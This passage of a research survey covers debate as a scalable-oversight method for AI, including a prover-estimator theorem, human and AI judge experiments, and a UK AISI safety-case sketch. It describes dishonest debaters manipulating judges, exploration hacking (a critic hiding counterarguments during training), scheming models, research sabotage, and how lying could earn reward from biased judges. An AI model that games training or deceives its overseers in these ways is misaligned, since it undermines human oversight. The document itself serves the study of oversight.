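When a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to be correct, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn it for certain. In the earlier example, where the claim is about the majority of published papers and two thirds support it, $\rho$ is only 4. To reverse that conclusion, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting papers, and Alice can then win a substantial bet by having one checked. In programming, Alice could make her case more stable by supplying many tests that are convincing together even if Bob doubts each one.

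If the argument is stable, an honest Alice can always catch a lying Bob. When he lies about a claim, he either contradicts himself at once with his estimates for the subclaims or has to lie about a subclaim too. Alice keeps pursuing the subclaim he lied about until he contradicts himself or a person gives a verdict. Each round counts $\rho$ times as much as the one before, so her gain from catching him outweighs any earlier losses.

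#### What the theorem guarantees

Let $d$ be the number of levels of subclaims. If Alice knows the correct answers to the subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful. And for any strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob, needing not too much more computing than she does, who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

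where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. Alice therefore earns the most by being right as often as possible.

The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even when her argument is unstable. Only an honest Alice depends on stability. The protocol may reject her true answer if her argument for it is fragile, but that is a safer mistake than accepting a false answer. Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this sense, since one wrong step invalidates them. The paper suggests that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and use the protocol for the rest.

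The guaranteed payoff can be very small. With three levels of subclaims ($d = 3$), it is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with $\rho^d$, which is 64 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1,000 if $\rho$ is 10.

The problem may not be solved, for two reasons. First, the paper proves that a suitable Bob exists by describing how to build him. The procedure starts with uninformed guesses, finds a way Alice could tell them from the truth, corrects them, and repeats. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires access to the truth, and the proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such a Bob. Second, the proof's bound on Bob's computing contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, though a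 trained Bob might need much less computing.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, which made the main result incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

The protocol also drops a part of the 2018 game that helps expose manipulation, Bob's explanation of what is wrong with Alice's argument. His probabilities can stop training from rewarding an obfuscated argument, but a person who reads that each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be right has not learned how the argument misleads. The paper acknowledges that its protocol lacks the back-and-forth of argument and counterargument, and expresses the hope that future work can combine the two.

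### Arguing for and against a belief

Experiments can test more directly whether lying puts a debater at a disadvantage. Carro and colleagues point out that most researchers equate lying with defending an answer the experimenters know is wrong. But a debater that believes the wrong answer is not lying, and may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. Carro and colleagues therefore compared how persuasive models were when arguing for and against their own beliefs.

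Carro and colleagues put 300 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times and then answered reworded versions. They kept the 145 questions on which all four were consistent. The models debated one another on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

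The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a question about 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models argued or in what order their arguments appeared. If the debaters shared most of the judge's moral views, as seems likely for the easier dilemmas, the side they believed was often the side the judge already favoured. The models were also more persuasive in consultancy when they argued for what they believed. A consultant has no opponent, so the advantage there cannot have come from lies being easy to refute.

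In another comparison, however, the researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 preferred the arguments against the model's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A judge who prefers polished arguments might therefore favor insincere ones. These results don't show how well a judge finds the truth, since the questions had no correct answers, and no people took part as judges.

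### Yudkowsky and Irving on stronger systems

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that people do not know how to build a superhuman AI safely. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener held a hand low or high to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that he did not expect today's institutions, or similar ones, to manage superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

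Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a theorem would not be enough to refute it. A protocol may work provided that developers choose the right questions, find good judges, notice when training has gone wrong and stop in time, but his claim stands if they cannot be relied on to do these things. The history of prover-estimator debate gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, because a careful group published a central theorem with a mistake in it, and some to Irving's, because other researchers caught the mistake.

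Irving and colleagues at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out a more hopeful view in a 2025 safety case sketch, an outline of the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system is safe. They argue that it would be enough to have a game in which honest answers earn the most, and evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Developers would not have to define or detect scheming, because a model playing the game nearly as well as possible must be answering correctly nearly all of the time.

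Such a model would still make some mistakes, so the sketch puts it where a few mistakes cannot do much damage. An AI agent would do research in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and send back something like a scientific paper. A version of the model trained as a checker would debate the paper several times, and people would use the paper only if it passed every time. They would then reset the datacentre. Training would continue throughout, so that the model could not behave well in training and stop afterwards.

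UK AISI's researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. Such a case would need a debate protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, human judgements that reliably favour correct answers, and a way to rule out exploration hacking. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. A critic might, for example, keep a good counterargument hidden from people by never using it. The researchers had ideas for detecting this but no dependable method.

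They also assumed a system that is "not extremely superhuman", so much of Yudkowsky's claim remains unanswered. Irving's theoretical work gives some reason to think that debate could work for more capable systems. The prover-estimator theorem compares Bob's computing power with Alice's and sets no limit on how far both may exceed the judge's. But like the earlier theorems, it assumes that the judge's final verdict is correct, and a more capable Alice will be better at steering the debate towards questions that people get wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation* leaves that problem to future protocols.

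## How well people judge debates when the debaters know more

The theorems about debate assume that the judge's final verdict is correct. Since 2022, researchers have tested real judges, mostly with questions about stories that the debaters have read and the judge has not. Arguments did not help people in the first two experiments, but debate helped a lot in two later ones. The experiments varied in several ways at once, so it takes some care to work out why their results differed.

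### Measuring a judge's reliability

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the judge gets right. An accuracy of 80% may be good or bad, depending on how the judge would have done without the debate. Researchers therefore also test judges who see only the question, and compare them with experts who can read everything. If $A$ is the judge's accuracy with debate, debate closes this share of the gap between the two:

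$$\frac{A - A_{\text{alone}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{alone}}}.$$

A judge who scores 50% alone and 80% with debate, on questions where experts score 90%, has closed three quarters of the gap.

The other usual comparison is with consultancy, which shows what the opponent adds to a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as everyday use of AI, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But consultants in these experiments are usually wrong half of the time, and people would soon stop using an assistant that was wrong so often, so beating consultancy is a fairly easy test for debate.

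Calibration measures whether judges know how reliable they are. A well-calibrated judge who reports being 70% sure is right 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by the judge's stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts fall into bin $b$. Good calibration limits the damage from bad debates, because people can set aside the verdicts that the judge was unsure about.

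The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. When two debaters defend opposite answers, a judge who picks the wrong one both accepts a bad answer and rejects a good one. When the judge has to accept or reject a single answer, these are separate mistakes. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a bad answer reinforces flawed work, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

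### Knowing more and being more skilled

Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over the judge. Suppose two mechanics are debating a car's condition and the driver is the judge. There is an information gap if the mechanics have read the car's service history and the driver has not, and a single page from it may settle the dispute. There is a capability gap if all three are looking at the same open gearbox but only the mechanics understand it. The driver then already has all the evidence, so a critic can help only by making some part of it easier to understand.

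Most experiments with human judges let the debaters read a text that is hidden from the judge. This information gap is easy to create and does not require debaters who are cleverer than the judge. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. The hardest questions are the ones most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but people with unlimited time got right. General knowledge is little help because the stories are invented.

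### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) let judges skim the story instead of hiding it. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose the correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose the wrong answer they had defended, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question.

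Some judges saw only the story, some also saw quotations that the writers on both sides had selected, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. Judges who saw only the story were right about 63 to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72 and 74%, but adding the arguments too lowered it slightly, to between 68 and 72%.

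In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. This is sensible when one of every two arguments is misleading, but it also means ignoring the honest one. These judges were no more or less accurate than the others.

The two arguments for each question were independent, so nobody pointed out what was wrong with the misleading one. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

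One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped some people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer called the masters bounty hunters, on the grounds that a demand for unharmed captives is typical of bounty hunters. Both sides had a critic. The one defending the correct answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The charge of manipulation came from the one defending the wrong answer, who called the correct argument "deceptive" for leaving out the masters' ill intent and supported this with a real quotation comparing the captives to rabbits in a snare.

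The counter-arguments did not help either. Judges with the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The arguments don't seem to have been especially bad, since two readers rated a sample above 7 out of 10 on average.

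### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of the New York University debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. A consultant could write twice as much as a debater, so that judges in both conditions could read the same amount per round.

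After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. At the end, the judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ was the probability that the judge had given to the correct answer and $t$ was the number of times they had asked for another round. The first term rewards honest reporting. A judge who is really 80% sure can expect $-0.72$ by stating 80%, but only $-0.92$ by stating 95%, because a confident mistake is so expensive. The second term discourages judges from dragging out the debate until they have read most of the story.

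Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that readers of the whole story would have scored about 92.5% rather than 100%, because a few questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The judges started close to 50%, so debate closed about 80% of the gap to 92.5% and consultancy about 56%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

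Judges did badly in consultancies because dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Judges scored an average of $-0.89$ in debates and $-1.24$ in consultancies, while a judge who stated 50% at the start and stopped would have scored $-1$. Most of the consultancy judges' shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds. Without that penalty, they would still only have about matched the score for stating 50%, even though they were right three times in four, because their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much.

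Debate also improved calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for consultancy. But judges who said after a debate that they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A manipulative debater could exploit this overconfidence, since people are least likely to recheck verdicts the judge feels certain about.

Michael and colleagues then read all the sessions in which the judge was wrong, about two dozen debates and as many consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer did not use the evidence well. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had just convinced them. The researchers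 attributed only 8% of the failures in each condition to rhetoric and style, though such influence could be easy to miss when reading the sessions afterwards.

In a few debates, the judge chose the wrong answer because the debater defending the correct one said something false and the opponent exposed it. At least one of these debaters had lied, thinking it would help. Judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to. This norm rightly penalizes manipulation, but it can also lead judges to the wrong answer.

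When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, often repeated quotations it had already used, and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It also lied unconvincingly, and judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer. They were right only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, perhaps because a consultant who makes no obvious mistake might still be lying.

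The experiment was not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through and the group of participants changed over the months. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04).

### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues made AI debaters more skilled without further training. On each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of the debater's argument, and another copy that had not read the story chose the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers limited each transcript to 900 words in total, whether it had one expert or two, so that judges would read the same amount.

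They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They did not use the correct answers to make this selection. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares the results with those of Michael and colleagues. The figure for people judging alone in the newer experiment comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

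| Experiment | Judges | Debaters and consultants | Judging alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 48% | 54% | 76% |

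Human judges were more accurate than the AI judge under every condition. After debates, they were somewhat underconfident, while the AI judge was overconfident. Human judges were at least 75% sure of their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 95–98%.

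The AI judge also favored longer arguments, and it sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, in some cases with more than 98% confidence both times. It sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for a person for testing whether a particular trick works.

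The main result about persuasion comes from a tournament that Khan and colleagues held between 20 versions of AI debaters, with AI judges. They ranked the debaters by how often they won, which does not require knowing the correct answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped the ones with wrong answers more.

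This is encouraging for anyone worried that better arguers will fool people more often. Results from human judges offer some support too, since their accuracy in debates fell when the researchers used two weaker AI debaters. But picking the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness only mildly compared with training a model on thousands of verdicts. All of these models had also already received training that made them inclined to be honest, and some conceded the debate when the researchers told them to defend a wrong answer.

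Human judges picked the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer chose poor quotations, often even though the story contained a line that would have settled the question.

### Why the results differ

The judges in the 2022 experiments could read at least part of the story and, with the help of quotations, were already right about three quarters of the time. To be useful, an argument had to raise their accuracy above that. When the story is hidden, a judge starts close to guessing, so any information from it will help.

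The experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments and quotations with judges who saw only the quotations, so whatever judges learned from the quotations alone counted in favour of the baseline. In the later experiments, it counted in favour of debate. Khan and colleagues separated the effects of quotations and arguments for an AI judge, which was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore did not help judges in either the Parrish or the Khan experiment, because arguments give a debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead.

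An opponent can still help, because a dishonest consultant can also quote accurately while leaving out the lines that would expose it, as happened in both of the later experiments. In a debate, the opponent supplies those lines. Much of debate's success with hidden stories may come from having two people search for evidence with opposite aims, and rather little from the judge's ability to weigh their arguments. Such a search would help against misleading selection, which made the list of plane crashes so effective, but would help less against a misleading interpretation of evidence that everyone can see.

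Debate might fail without verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could then invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% reported relying mostly on quotations.

Michael and colleagues suspected that length and interaction also mattered. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure, and judges could ask about anything that bothered them. Other results give this less support. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could ask questions were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished debate. AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) they were equally accurate after one round and two. In the two-turn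 experiment by Parrish and colleagues, human judges, who could also read the story, were right 72.8% of the time after the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.

The debaters' skill is a better explanation. Human judges gained nothing from debates between plain GPT-4 debaters, but gained 10 points over consultancy when the debaters were debate team members or AI models selected for persuasiveness. Skill cannot explain everything, since the writers in 2022 were capable too. But they each wrote only one argument and could not respond to a judge or correct a misunderstanding.

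Human judges sided with the truth in 84 to 88% of debates, so training on their verdicts should reward honesty by a wide margin. But those figures are averages over stories about which the judges had no opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55% chance of being correct, so their experiment cannot show how someone with a strong view on the question would have judged.

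### When the judge sees everything

Hidden-text experiments cannot show whether debate helps when the judge has all the evidence but is less capable than the debaters. So far, the main tests of debate with this kind of capability gap have used weaker AI models as judges.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy (a single AI advocate) and a judge answering alone, on tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about texts hidden from the judge. When the researchers assigned the answers to be defended, debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat judging alone on the hidden-text tasks, but results on the others were mixed. Where debate beats consultancy but not a judge working alone, the second debater may only be undoing the harm that a single advocate causes, which a supervisor could avoid more easily by not listening to the advocate.

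Forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer may therefore make debate look better than it is. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose its own answer. He argued that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, provided its training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This kind of consultant is a fairer comparison because it is wrong only when the model makes a mistake or chooses to be wrong.

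*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses this comparison. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The experiments used five pairs of models, 976 programming problems, and 120 logic puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids.

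They measured the judges with a score called macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{2r + m + f},$$

where $r$ is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, $m$ the number of wrong ones it accepts, and $f$ the number of correct ones it rejects. The F1 score for correct solutions works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

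The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, compared with consultancy. It also shows how often judges did some checking of their own in the transcripts where they reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
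| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. When a proposer explained its solution unopposed, the judge tended to agree with it, right or wrong. The critic gave the judge a specific reason to reject the solution.

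Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's informal account of these experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes how this worked on one programming problem. The program had to build a tree with $n$ points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected a request as impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and suggested trying $n=3$ and $s=3$. The judge then worked out for itself that the total must be at least 5, saw that the program would fail to reject this request, and rejected the program.

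In another failed debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when $n=0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that seemed to check this case, but the table used a special rule for $n=0$ that was not in the program. The judge then confidently rejected the criticism, and its verdict would look careful to a person who read nothing else.

#### What the critic has to contribute

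Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the solution. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. Second, the judge treated criticisms as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise each side's arguments.

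An invented example helps to show why both conditions might matter. Suppose a judge is right about 70% of solutions on its own, a critic is right about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree 36% of the time, and the critic is right in 71% of those disagreements. A judge who always defers to the critic will be right 85% of the time. One who checks, and settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, will be right

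$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.80 \times 0.36 \approx 88\%$$

of the time. If the critic is also right only 70% of the time, deferring gains nothing, but checking still raises the judge to 83%.

In principle, a judge who checks well can benefit from a critic no better than the judge, as long as they make different mistakes. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judges do not seem to have caught many of the critics' errors, though they may have checked a great deal.

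To expose manipulation, a judge needs to reject false accusations as well as accept true ones. The critics in these experiments had no instructions to attack correct solutions. They could agree with the proposer, and most of their mistakes were agreeing too readily, so the judges rarely faced an invented flaw. A judge who does about as well as an honest critic might do much worse when the critic is dishonest.

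Rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge's verdicts. When the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first message, its macro-F1 in the successful pairs was about the same as after a full debate, and 94 to 99% of its verdicts were identical. Once the critic had suggested a specific input, the judge could try it, and further argument rarely changed the verdict. Leaving out rebuttals takes less compute, but it may work only because the flaws were easy to confirm and the critics were mostly sincere, since a reply is most valuable when the accusation is false. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they did not test.

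Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the most capable models were also the ones that benefited. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7.3, because the original prompt had made the judge too suspicious in consultancies.

Programs and puzzles also have correct answers that a computer can check, and a single failing example is enough to refute a solution. Research can rarely be checked this way, and Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, found little to no benefit from debate over a lone AI judge in detecting sabotaged research. Elasky and colleagues had difficulty even with mathematics in some pilot debates, because models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could truthfully point out a bad step and lead the judge to wrongly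 reject the answer.

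## How prior beliefs and rhetorical tricks affect human judges

Judges in the hidden-story experiments began without an opinion, but people who supervise an AI will often already have one about the question or the AI. Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks, such as writing at length or borrowing experts' vocabulary. Either problem could push a judge's accuracy below the 50% that honest debaters need in training.

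### Judges with views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges with firm views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. The judges had to say whether specific claims about the disease were true, which experts had already checked against journal articles. A judge's general outlook was only a rough guide to whether a claim was true. Someone who trusts masks may not know how well a home-made cloth mask blocks a virus compared with a surgical one.

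GPT-4o played both debaters in the debates and the single consultant in the consultancies, where it was wrong about half the time. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
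| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. After consultancy, the mainstream judges did worse than before and the sceptics did somewhat better, so debate's lead over consultancy among the sceptics was only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

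In the consultancies, judges giving up correct answers was a bigger problem than judges clinging to firm views. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge switched about half the time, and mainstream judges switched 60% of the time. In debates, an opponent defended the judge's original answer. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

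Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Those with at least 70% confidence switched to the right answer only a third of the time, compared with 62% for those with confidence below 40%.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's stated confidence in verdict $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. By this measure, people who had listened to a consultant would have done better to say 50% every time, and people who had followed a debate did only slightly better than that.

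### Judging an AI that is usually right

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI. Unlike the consultants in most experiments, an AI in everyday use is usually right, and the people checking it know this. To study this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the two-choice questions, which covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language.

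Each person worked through 48 questions. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. They would have scored 75% by copying GPT-4's answer every time. Their confidence in its answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated finding nothing against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One participant, confused by a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

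Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of it may have been reasonable, because an honest search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence that there is none. That evidence is even weaker if people searched in the wrong place. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

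Trusting the AI may also explain an earlier success. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an AI answered exam questions better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with fewer correct answers. They suspect that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they had any and otherwise copied the AI. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI does not.

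The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment closer to debate. Each of its 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which answered three of them (75%) correctly on its own. Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

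The arguments made people less deferential to GPT-3.5. After the conversation, the odds participants gave its answer were, on average, about five times as high as before among those who had not read the arguments, and about three times as high among those who had. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. But their probabilities were worse overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for those who had not read them.

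It is not always a mistake to defer. Suppose that an AI's answers are right with probability $a$, and that a judge who goes by the debate alone sides with the truth with probability $q$, whether or not the AI is right. If the judge finds against the AI, the probability that the AI was right after all is

$$\frac{a(1-q)}{a(1-q) + (1-a)q}.$$

This is less than one half only if $q > a$. With an AI that is right 75% of the time and a judge who is right 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 debates, the AI would still be right in 56% of the debates it lost. A person who wanted the best answer would therefore have to ignore the verdict, but the fall from 75% to 56% would still be a good reason to ask an expert.

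### Starting from a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a harder test in which judges' general beliefs pointed them directly towards the right or the wrong answer. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs. They kept the numbers of judges with true and false general views roughly equal. The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, for example, but someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that the country explored such flights in the 1970s and concluded that they were not viable.

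One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true claim and another defended the false one. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part, and each judged only one exchange. In the basic version, 92 people answered the question before and after reading the debate. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), a statistically significant increase. In the consultancies, 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 were right after.

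An accuracy of 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If 92 people guessed at random, they would get at least 53 answers right about 9% of the time. The rise also looks larger because the judges started below chance, as many of them held a belief that led them to the wrong answer. A debate that just confused everybody into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%.

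The way people switched after the debates suggests that they were not just guessing, since people who are guessing abandon right and wrong answers equally often. Of the 54 people who had been wrong, 19 (35%) changed their minds, compared with only 4 of the 38 (11%) who had been right. Debate therefore moved people toward the right answer overall, though many were still wrong afterward. In the consultancies, 41% of those who had been wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who had been right.

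Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the true general view. It rose much more among those with the false view, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. There were only 45 such judges, so their real rate could be somewhat above one half. At 44.4%, a debater in training that could tell which judges held a false view would get more reward by lying to them. The sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment reached 69%, perhaps because their outlook had not committed them to a wrong answer on most of the individual claims.

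The researchers asked another 89 people about a different claim on the same subject after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the result for the original claim but could be due to chance. People's confidence rose more after a consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after a debate (from 58 to 68), even though accuracy did not improve after a consultancy.

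### AI models as opinionated judges

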